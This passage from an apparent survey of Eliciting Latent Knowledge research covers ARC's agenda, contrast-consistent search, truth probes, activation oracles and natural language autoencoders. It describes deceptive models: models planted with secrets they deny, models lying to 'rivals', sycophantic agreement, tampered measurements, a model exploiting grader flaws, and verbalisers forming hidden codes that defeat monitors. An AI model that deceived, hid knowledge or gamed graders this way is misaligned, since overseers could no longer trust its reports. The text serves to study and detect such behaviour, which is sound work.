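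*Low probability estimation in language models*, ARC's 2024 summary of the work, compares two ways to estimate the probability that a model produces a rare token. Importance sampling draws more of the inputs likely to produce the token, then corrects for the oversampling. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and uses it to estimate cases the sample doesn't contain. Both did better than plain sampling on small transformers, but activation extrapolation, which was closer to ARC's ideas, did worse than importance sampling. This is only a first experiment, but it doesn't support ARC's approach.

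In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) chose a more specific goal, which *Competing with sampling* describes as understanding a network's outputs better than is possible by random sampling. The conjecture behind this goal is the matching sampling principle, which Hilton explained in *Low probability estimation*, an October 2025 talk. It states that whatever people can estimate by sampling, they should be able to estimate at least as well with a "mechanistic" algorithm that uses the structure of the computation.

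*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (June 2026), gives an example. Each whole number up to 2³⁰, about a billion, is assigned +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average. Suppose a check of 1,000 random numbers finds 520 of the first kind and 480 of the second. The sampling estimate is 40/1,000, or 0.04, because it assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. A mechanistic estimate assumes that the two kinds are equally common and unrelated from number to number, so it treats the unchecked numbers as averaging zero. It gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004, which is much closer because the true average is almost zero.

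Sampling is a poor guide to a deceptive model because a model that has behaved well in every test may still behave badly on an input nobody has tried. A mechanistic method therefore never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. By mid-2026, ARC had an algorithm that estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simple type of neural network, more efficiently than sampling. It calculates statistics for the first layer, then uses each layer's statistics to calculate those of the next until it reaches the output. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd also opened a public contest to improve on ARC's algorithms.

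These results apply to networks with random weights. Training adds structure that makes the default guesses wrong, as the odd numbers did for twin primes, so the estimator needs advice about that structure. Winer wrote that ARC did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. Cryptographic obfuscation, which ARC had already raised as an objection to contest entries, could also hide the structure of a finished network. ARC therefore plans to record the structure as it forms during training.

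The plan has moved somewhat away from asking an AI questions. ARC would use the recorded structure to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, then train the model to lower that estimate. Someone still has to define a catastrophe mathematically, and the definition must distinguish a good world from one that only looks good to the user. Winer called this the most neglected part of the agenda. Anomaly detection could help, but it was "mostly on the back burner". Winer couldn't explain how it would work and didn't think anyone else at ARC could either.

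### The 2021 forecasts

In 2021, Christiano put the chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year that would change ARC's picture of the problem at 25%. By the end of 2022, ARC had switched from searching for better penalties to searching for explanations, and had published a mathematical account of what an explanation might be. But the central idea was already in the 2021 appendix, and ARC had neither an algorithm nor a clear account of why the problem was hard. This was more a change of direction than the major progress Christiano had in mind.

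The 50% forecast remains unresolved because it was about whether a solution is possible, not whether anyone would find one. A reference page on the LessWrong forum still listed ELK as an open problem in January 2025, and ARC's accounts from 2026 describe a method it has not yet built.

Christiano became ARC's executive director again in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he divided the programme into two bets. He thought it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but less likely than not that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He put ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. Matolcsi had reported that ARC's staff usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, and his own estimate was much lower.

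Christiano considered 10% enough to justify the work. He guessed that existing alignment methods had a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI became broadly superhuman, and he regarded ARC's approach as the most promising single backup. He also thought that if the approach fails, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, between February and August 2027.

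## Looking for truth in language models' activations

ARC was looking for a method that could not fail, but other researchers studied ELK in language models they could run and measure, and accepted methods that usually work. Their main tool is the probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. Most probes are linear, which means they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe's score depends on how far an input's activations lie along it. Because a linear probe does so little computation, it can tell true statements from false ones only if the model has already computed most of what distinguishes them.

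### Contrast-consistent search

An overseer normally needs labels to train a probe, and has none for the questions that matter most. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true:

1. Write out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once followed by "Yes" (x⁺) and once by "No" (x⁻).
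2. Run the model on both texts and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This is meant to stop the probe from simply detecting the last word.
4. Train a linear probe that gives each text a probability p of being true, with weights that minimise the average loss over all the questions.

Loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

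The first term penalizes inconsistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second rewards confidence. Without it, a probe could reach zero loss by giving every text a probability of 0.5. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. The estimated probability of "yes" is then the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, or 0.85.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten sets of questions about topics such as film reviews, news and common sense. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The answer that the model rated more probable, after a correction for bias towards one answer, was right 67.2% of the time. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. They also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models' accuracy changed little, but UnifiedQA's fell from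 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so CCS was doing more than repeating the model's output.

The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation was more accurate on the test questions, so CCS could never score below 50%. They also tried the direction along which the paired activations differ most, which can be found without a consistency condition. It often separated true from false about as well as CCS did.

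### Banana, shed and Alice

A year later, Google researchers showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) that the CCS loss can't single out knowledge. For any property h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h is perfectly consistent. It is also perfectly confident, because one of its two probabilities is always 0, so its loss is zero. The property could be whether the question has an even number of letters, or whether a person watching the SmartVault's video would think the diamond was safe. They also proved that, for a slightly corrected loss, any probe can be turned into one that gives arbitrary answers at the same loss.

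The theorems leave open whether a linear probe can represent all these properties and whether training would find them. Which probe CCS finds depends on what stands out in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They randomly added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, then identified the added word with 100% accuracy, while their accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to chance. Both texts in a pair end in the same added word, so a probe that identifies it has to detect a combination, such as "positive" with "Shed" or "negative" with "Banana". Chinchilla's activations evidently contained that combination in a form that a linear probe could read.

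In another experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, also chosen at random, and the probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's. In a subtler version, the task was to name the topic of a text. The prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt did not give her answer to the final question. Almost half the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies and did well on the other topics.

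These last probes resemble ARC's human simulator. They are right where Alice is right and wrong where she is wrong, and her opinions are as consistent as the truth. But the human simulator fits labels that people supply, whereas CCS uses no labels and found Alice's opinion because that opinion was prominent. When Farquhar and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on correct labels, it worked well in all their experiments. That remedy fails against a human simulator, because people cannot correctly label the cases that fool them. Farquhar and colleagues also concede that a probe may not have been tracking Alice's beliefs. Where the prompt stated her opinion, the probe might only have detected whether two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" matched.

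In *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits*, an essay that accompanied the original paper, Burns (2022) had accepted that CCS might find "what a human would say". He expected a future model to represent only a few such truth-like features, which researchers could list and compare. Farquhar and colleagues replied that representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. Burns's test for telling the features apart used questions too hard for any person, on which the feature for human opinion should stay near 50% while the feature for the model's own belief should be confident. This test has trouble with the reporter from ARC's counterexample to AI-assisted science. That reporter reasons as well as people could after a great deal of research, so it would be confident about many questions that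 nobody can answer today.

Researchers have since found better ways to work without labels, but the problem of prominence remains. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for logically consistent answers that the model can predict from one another. When the task was to tell whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, the method drew more accurate answers from the model than prompting with labels from human annotators, who were right only 60% of the time. But when the researchers arbitrarily defined good poems as those that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

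Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS and several alternatives, including probes that learn from easy labeled questions, under three less favourable conditions:

- **Something else is more prominent than truth.** When statements by politicians differed in both accuracy and political leaning, most methods found the leaning, even if the prompt asked about accuracy.
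- **Nearly all the examples are of one kind.** An overseer looking for malicious code will mostly have harmless code to learn from.
- **Some questions have no answer.** The researchers mixed mathematical solutions with political value judgments, to which a good method should give middling scores.

No method worked reliably under any of these conditions. Combining several probes, or combining labeled easy questions with unlabeled hard ones, helped only partly.

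### Models that err for Bob

To test whether a probe follows the truth or the model's output, researchers need a model that can answer correctly but sometimes doesn't. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) introduced 96 such models, made from eight base models with up to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered one kind of question correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and made a systematic error when it contained "Bob", as in EleutherAI's work on anomaly detection. In the addition task, for example, the error is to add one to the first digit of the sum, so with "Bob" in the prompt the model accepts 23 + 45 = 78 and rejects 23 + 45 = 68.

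Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. This setup imitates the position of an overseer who has trustworthy labels only for easy cases in which the model is truthful. The correct answer and the model's output are nearly always the same on the training questions, so the labels do not determine which of the two a probe should follow when Bob is in the prompt.

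They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank false cases above true ones. They then calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour each method recovered:

Share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

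The floor, 0.53, came from a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and the ceiling, 0.87, from a probe trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions. The best method reached 0.79, which is about three quarters of the way:

| Method | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 72% |
| Difference in means | 69% |
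| Logistic regression | 68% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 60% |
| CCS, trained on Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS, trained on all questions, including Bob's | 15% |

Logistic regression fits the weights that best predict the labels, while the difference in means subtracts the average activations for false cases from the average for true ones. When the methods didn't have to generalize from easy to hard questions, the best one recovered 89% of the gap. CCS did worst when it used unlabeled data from everywhere, as its inventors intended. On one of the models, Mistral 7B, the share of the gap CCS recovered also fell from 67% to about zero when the questions came in a mixture of different wordings.

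The choice of layer mattered as much as the method. A language model processes its input through a series of layers, and probes on the middle layers usually still gave the correct answer when Bob appeared. Probes on later layers sometimes gave Bob's answer instead, presumably because the model was preparing its output. Mallen and colleagues recommended using the earliest layer whose probe scores at least 95% as far above chance as the best layer's probe, measured on the probes' training questions. An overseer can apply this rule without labels for the hard cases.

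A probe trained on correct labels for Bob's questions could recover 98% of the gap, so the activations contained nearly all the information. The drop from 98% to 75% came from not knowing which direction to read. However, the models were small and had been trained on correct answers in the same format as Bob's errors. An advanced AI might never have had a reason to put its knowledge in that format.

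### Programs that lose a diamond

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, turned the SmartVault into a test for real models. For *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) generated short Python programs in which a vault starts with a diamond, and a protector and a robber each take several actions. Three measurements then check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program, all three measurements are positive even though the robber has replaced the diamond with an equally hard rock, because other code makes the vault report the right shine and description.

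A language model learns to predict the measurements. The researchers have a trusted set of programs, in which the measurements are always right, and a larger untrusted set that includes tampering. In the diamond data, one in five of the untrusted training programs with three positive measurements had in fact lost the diamond. The task is to distinguish these from programs that kept it, without any correct labels for the untrusted set. Three other datasets have the same structure:

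| Dataset | What tampering looks like | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Code removes the diamond and deceives all three measurements | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI fakes its company's profits for an auditor | Looking for evidence of tampering worked best, but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Unrelated edits imitate the edits that should signal a certain condition | The same technique worked best, but fell short of a probe with correct labels |
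| Function correctness | A wrong program passes its tests | No technique closed much of the gap, and the baselines did better than most |

The paper is inconsistent about how well the techniques did on the diamond programs. According to its discussion, they did much worse than a probe trained on correct labels, but according to its summary, they did almost as well.

The technique that did best on the stories and the texts uses cases in which the measurements disagree. If the contents of the vault seem hard but not shiny, somebody has probably tampered with the measurements and partly failed. A probe learns to recognise such cases from the model's activations, in the hope that successful tampering produces similar ones. ARC's contest specifically ruled out relying on this similarity. Roger and colleagues considered the texts and the function tests less realistic because failed tampering left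 no strong evidence in them.

The simplest idea was to train a probe on the trusted programs alone and hope it would carry over, much like ARC's baseline reporter. On the stories, the probe scored well below 0.5, so it tended to rate faked profits above real ones.

### Which kinds of truth carry over

By 2026, researchers had tested truth probes on larger models and on many more kinds of falsehood. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes in Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But probes did barely better than chance on two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

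In the first kind, a user claims expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and suggests an answer, and the model abandons its own answer to agree. In the second, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expects a false statement and a true one counts as the lie. A probe trained on the second kind scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, well below chance.

The agreeable model is the more worrying case for ELK, because its answers follow what a person believes. An agreeable model's lies seem to become harder to detect after the training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. Before that training, probes for ordinary truths scored 0.74 on these lies in both the 70-billion-parameter Llama and a smaller one. Afterwards, they scored 0.62 in the larger model and 0.59 in the smaller one.

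When Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the kinds together, it did well on all of them, so the model does have a general direction for truth, which the narrower probes had missed. The overseer could likewise add examples in which a user is confidently wrong. As with ARC's human operator who tries to fool observers, this works only for errors that somebody on the overseer's side can recognise. The model may also not rely on the general direction. Pushing the activations along the narrower directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while pushing them along the general one made it slightly less confident. This counts against the general direction because Herrmann and Levinstein require that a model use its beliefs.

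Other results also suggest that a single probe will not be enough. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for choosing probes for particular kinds of deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined eight earlier probes and found that some that their developers had presented as deception detectors had effectively learned only to detect falsehoods. The probes differed mainly in the data used to build them.

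### Truth, belief and the expected answer

ARC feared two reporters that agree throughout training and disagree afterwards. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, September 2026) reproduces this almost exactly in a small experiment. It gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and trains it to tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained on ally cases to detect the truth gets exactly the same labels as one trained to detect the expected answer.

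One model, Gemma-2-9B, learned to give every rival a false answer. At its last layer, the probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit when the model answered rivals. It ranked the cases almost perfectly in reverse, as a probe for the expected answer would. But a probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score did not mean that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

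The labels sometimes led to the right reading. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, probes trained on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. Jayabahu also compared two probes in Llama-3.1-8B, which followed an instruction to deceive. Both were perfect on allies, but on the same set of rivals one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Choosing the right probe required data about rivals, which an overseer lacks when nobody can detect the deception. As in the quirky models, earlier layers were safer. Probes trained on allies reached 1.000 at those layers even in the models whose last layer reversed the ranking.

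The prompt stated the secret bit, so the successful probe may only have been reading a copy of the prompt. In versions where the model had to infer the bit, none of the models deceived reliably. The probe trained on both groups also had about twice as many examples. The experiment shows that the same labels can fit both the truth and something else, but it does not show how a model would store a fact it had worked out itself.

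It also leaves open whether models represent the truth separately from what a person believes. When a prompt tells a capable model that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is really red, the model can answer questions about both. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) reports that the model uses a common "slot" for the colour, which doesn't indicate whether it holds Anna's belief or reality. A separate mechanism, at the question's position in the text, selects which of the two to read. Altering the slot changed the model's answers about reality as much as its answers about Anna. A probe that reads the slot might therefore find a colour without showing whether it is the real one or the one Anna believes. To tell, the overseer would also have to understand the selection mechanism.

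A probe can also respond to a reply's wording instead of its truth. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although they have been shown to know them. On Llama-3.3-70B, the benchmark's own probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies, where chance is 0.5. Al Zami and colleagues also tried directions derived from models playing honest and deceptive characters. One of these directions flagged nearly every reply of "I do not know", whether it was true or false.

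They then built a direction from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. Since the replies were identical, the direction could not depend on their wording. It distinguished lies from identically worded honest denials in two models, and narrowly in a third, but not in a fourth. They compared six detectors at thresholds that allowed false alarms on 1% of honest answers, and none caught half of the lies in any model. Even a perfect version of this direction would indicate only that the model has an answer, not what the answer is.

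### What a linear direction can contain

These experiments are good evidence that language models have more usable knowledge than they express, and that some of it is easy to read. In Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe has one weight for each of the 8,192 activations in a layer. If such a simple rule can distinguish true from false statements about geography, logic and fiction, the model must already have something close to the human concept of truth. This supports the view that ontology mismatch will be mild in practice. The results also make probes useful as one check among several. Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can help even if it is no more accurate than the model's answers or human judgment, as long as it makes different mistakes.

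In ARC's hard case, no single direction represents "the diamond is in the room". A linear probe would then find nothing, or find a simpler feature that fits the labels, such as what people will believe. A larger, non-linear probe would have the problem that Sutter and colleagues demonstrated with their flexible maps.

Researchers also don't test probes on that case, because they need to know the right answers to score them. Instead, they use facts that people can check and treat some of them as if nobody could. Mallen and colleagues' "hard" questions, for instance, include sums with larger numbers. A high score shows that a probe carries over from easy sums to harder ones in a particular model, but not that it would carry over to a kind of tampering people have no concept of. A method must also handle that kind of tampering to meet ARC's worst-case standard.

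## Recovering knowledge that a model has been trained to withhold

Researchers can also hide a fact in a model on purpose, so that they know the answer and can score every attempt to recover it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they knew it:

- One version of Gemma 2 9B gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it.
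- Another version of Gemma 2 9B gives advice that suits a user of one gender, but denies knowing the user's gender.
- A version of Llama 3.3 70B follows instructions written in Base64, a simple text encoding, but won't reveal what they say. One instruction might be to reply in Polish.

A smaller language model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret. The models mostly refused to reveal it when the researchers asked outright. Two methods that did not involve reading the models' internals helped the auditor most. In prefilling, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In a variant, they had the model write the user's next message, because the secrecy training applied mainly to the assistant's replies. With these methods, the auditor found the user's gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time.

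Cywiński and colleagues also tried reading the models' activations with two tools. The logit lens shows which words the activations at a middle layer already make likely, and a sparse autoencoder breaks activations into features that people can label. Both helped the auditor find the gender and the instruction, but less than prefilling did. No method did much to reveal the secret word at first, though prefilling worked better when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

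The researchers say reading activations gave weaker results because a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret. The activations then contain the secret in only some of the replies, although the weights still hold it. When the researchers asked ordinary questions that required the model to use its secret, reading activations helped in most settings. ARC's predictor has to use its knowledge of tampering to forecast the video, so in that respect it should be easier to read than a model that refuses.

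Planted secrets can also make reading activations look more effective than it is. In an earlier draft by Cywiński and colleagues, the tools did much better on the secret word because a small, specialised training set had biased the activations towards it. The researchers then mixed ten times as much unrelated chat into the training data, and most of the advantage disappeared.

### Facts that a developer's training suppressed

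A secret that arose in ordinary training might differ from one that an experimenter planted. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, therefore studied models whose Chinese developers had trained them to censor politically sensitive subjects. When asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, these models often refuse to answer, change the subject or make false statements. They occasionally answer correctly, so they must have some of the knowledge.

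The main tests used two Qwen3 models, with 32 billion and 8 billion parameters. Casademunt and colleagues asked 90 questions on 12 subjects, collected ten answers to each, and compared them with more than 1,500 facts taken from one uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, and checked by another. They counted a fact as recovered if more answers included it than contradicted it.

The smaller model's answers contained 26% of the facts when no method was applied and 73% after honesty fine-tuning, which trained it on examples of honest answers. None of these examples concerned the censored subjects, so the facts must have come from the model itself. This method requires the overseer to alter the model's training but not to read its activations.

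Two other strong methods required only control over the text. One put 16 correctly answered general questions before the sensitive one. The other dropped the chat format and had the model continue a document that contrasts a censored AI's reply with one from an "Unbiased AI". Both worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. However, no method eliminated false answers. Having the Qwen models write the user's next message made them less honest than they were without any special method.

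Some of these methods may have weakened the censorship rather than encouraged honesty, because filling the prompt with unrelated conversations also helped, as did fine-tuning on one ordinary chat dataset. Having the model continue a document as an "Unbiased AI" has a further limitation for ELK. A language model can imitate the accurate accounts people have written of Tiananmen, but if a theft fools every observer, even the most convincing imitation of an unbiased human report will be wrong.

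Reading a model's internals brought no clear advantage. Casademunt and colleagues found a few sparse autoencoder features that seemed to provide additional information, but most only reflected the words that activated them. They found no evidence that the autoencoders were an effective way to recover the facts. To detect false answers, they showed a model its own answer as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate. The censored models did this almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini. Linear probes needed much less computation, but they did worse than this question on the larger model and about equally well on the smaller one. However, when asked directly whether it had just said anything inaccurate, the smaller model answered yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

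### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, which makes it a close practical counterpart to ARC's reporter. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built one in the following way:

1. The model under investigation, called the target, processes some text, and the researchers copy its activations at one layer.
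2. The oracle, which is a fine-tuned copy of the target, receives a question along with a row of placeholder symbols.
3. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add one copied activation vector, v, to the oracle's own activation vector, h, at each placeholder.
4. The oracle finishes its calculation and answers in ordinary language.

The addition in step 3 follows this formula, where the double bars mean the length of a vector:

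h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The formula scales v to the same length as h, so the oracle can take activations from different layers without further adjustment.

Training used about a million examples. In roughly 600,000, the oracle had to predict the words before or after the place where the activations came from. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement was true, and 64,000 were questions about an assistant's instructions. As with ARC's baseline reporter, the researchers could supply the right answer to every example. None of the training activations came from a model with a planted secret.

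The oracles did better on the secrets from Cywiński and colleagues than earlier tools for reading activations. Questioning with methods such as prefilling was still much better for the encoded instruction:

| What the model hides | Best questioning method | Best earlier tool for reading activations | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word | Little success | 4% | 21% |
| Encoded instruction | Over 90% | 52% | 59% |
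| User's gender | Over 90% | Less successful than questioning | At least as successful as questioning |

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle often guesses, because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty. A correct answer therefore may not have come from the activations. The oracle might recover the words the target model was reading and then answer from its own knowledge. ARC feared something similar from the human simulator, which reads only the forecast video.

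### Reading the target or recovering its text

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tested this possibility on two earlier methods for putting activations into words. On Llama 3.1 8B, the better method averaged 64% across questions about six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency. A copy of the model that saw the original text but no activations also averaged 64%. On a second model, the text-only version scored higher, 68% to 61%. High scores on these questions are therefore not evidence that a method reads what the target model knows.

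Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations. When another model answered from the reconstructed text, it did about as well as the better method on most of the questions. They also gave the explaining model and the target different knowledge. The explaining model often answered from its own knowledge, even when the target lacked that knowledge.

To prevent an oracle from succeeding by recovering the prompt's text, Karvonen and colleagues trained targets on invented biographies and then gave them only a person's name. The oracle had to supply details such as the person's favourite food. It was right about 14% of the time on open models, compared with 5% for an untrained copy, and 35% of the time on Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracle must have got some information from the targets, because neither the prompt nor its own training contained the biographies.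 But the targets answered more than 80% of open-ended questions correctly when asked directly.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested an oracle on the same text while varying the information given to the target model. One version of a problem gave a swimming pool's dimensions as 25 metres by 10 metres. Another gave only the area, which wasn't enough to solve the problem. The oracle received activations from neutral phrases that appeared in both solutions, such as "That means we only need to". It gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing information. It also reported missing information in 59% of the complete problems.

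An oracle that read the target's view of the problem should have distinguished the two versions if the activations encoded the difference. The activations from the neutral phrases may not have encoded it, and a probe could have helped to check. Jakkli and colleagues used a probe in another test, where the target changed its answer to agree with a user but never mentioned the user in its reasoning. The oracle's AUROC was 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, and the probe's was 0.77. The comparison favors the probe because they scored it on its own training examples.

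They also returned to the censored Qwen models. Because the oracle was a copy of Qwen, it contained the same knowledge of the censored events and could describe them without reading any activations. On some questions, its answers revealed more when the researchers removed the activations. Training it as an oracle had apparently weakened its censorship. A summary of the work for a 2026 conference, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends removing the activations as a standard check.

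There were also signs that the oracles could read some information from the target's activations. When the researchers pushed the target's activations slightly towards the concept of a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it became visible in the target's writing. The oracle was also better at predicting the words that came before a passage than a model that saw only the passage.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the poor results to how researchers score answers. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "no" to everything, but the probability they assign to "yes" can still be informative. On one test for undue agreement with a user, the original oracle had an accuracy of 50% but an AUROC of 0.83. The scoring method cannot explain the 0.60 in the earlier test, which was already an AUROC.

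Bauer and colleagues also improved the oracle's training. They trained it on questions about the next part of a model's reasoning, written so that the text so far did not answer them, and gave it activations from five layers at once. On their own set of tests, where 0 is chance, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new oracle still often invented details, though fewer than before.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) points out that an oracle's answer doesn't show how certain it is. Bauer and colleagues estimated certainty by asking the same question ten times. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of the ten agreed, the answer was right 94.3% of the time, but this happened in only 19.4% of cases. Checking for agreement filters out random guesses but not wrong answers that the oracle gives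 consistently. In another test by Jakkli and colleagues, the oracle kept answering "10" or "12" to arithmetic problems, even when the right answer was −8,369.

The choice of starting model also affects how well an oracle works. *Activation oracles significantly underperform*, a LessWrong post, reports that oracles trained from models that already had an unwanted habit rarely identified that habit in the target. Starting from an earlier version without the habit would avoid this problem, but an overseer may not have one, especially if the habit arose early in training. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also found that fine-tuned oracles can fail to ever mention particular concepts, even when those concepts are present in the activations.

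### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

Natural language autoencoders avoid the need for labelled questions. Anthropic researchers introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation vector h into a description z of a few short paragraphs. A second model, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training makes the average squared distance between the two as small as possible:

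Loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

R(z) is the rebuilt vector. The finished autoencoders accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

The design closely resembles the most common kind of prizewinning entry in ARC's 2022 contest. Those entries rewarded a reporter if an auxiliary model could use its answers to guess the predictor's activations. ARC had warned that such a reporter could hide a code in its answers. The verbaliser's training loss does not require its descriptions to be true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues relied on the verbaliser's initial training. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read each text, trained the verbaliser on these summaries, and then penalised large departures from that style. In early runs without this preparation, some descriptions became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

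The researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French to check for hidden codes. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words. By contrast, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that pairs of verbalisers and reconstructors consistently developed private codes in which reconstruction depended on false statements. This was in an artificial setting where the researchers knew exactly what each activation represented. Two natural changes to the training did not solve the problem.

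Even without a code, the descriptions contain many false details. One description of a poem's activations included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the poem. Removing true statements usually harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too unreliable to use for checking individual statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for repeated themes and confirm them by other methods.

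Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also tests the autoencoder on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model had learned about supposed flaws in the system that graded its answers and tried to exploit them, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. An AI auditor trying to discover this motive succeeded 12–15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when it had other tools for reading internals. In both cases, the auditor had no access to the data that had created the motive. Reading activations with the autoencoder clearly helped, though the auditor still failed in most attempts.

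The source of the successful descriptions is less clear. The verbaliser began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained information about the supposed flaws. It may have read the motive from the activations, or the activations may have triggered information stored in its weights. Either would help an auditor who wants to know about a lasting motive, but the distinction is crucial for the SmartVault. A copy of the predictor might contain information about how thieves usually operate, but it would have to read the activations from a particular forecast to report whether a thief takes the diamond in that forecast.

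*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to reduce this confusion. Autoencoders trained on original models mostly worked on lightly fine-tuned versions without retraining, and their descriptions could help identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. An overseer with a clean earlier version of the model could therefore use an autoencoder that had never learned the secret.

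### Knowledge that a model cannot report when asked

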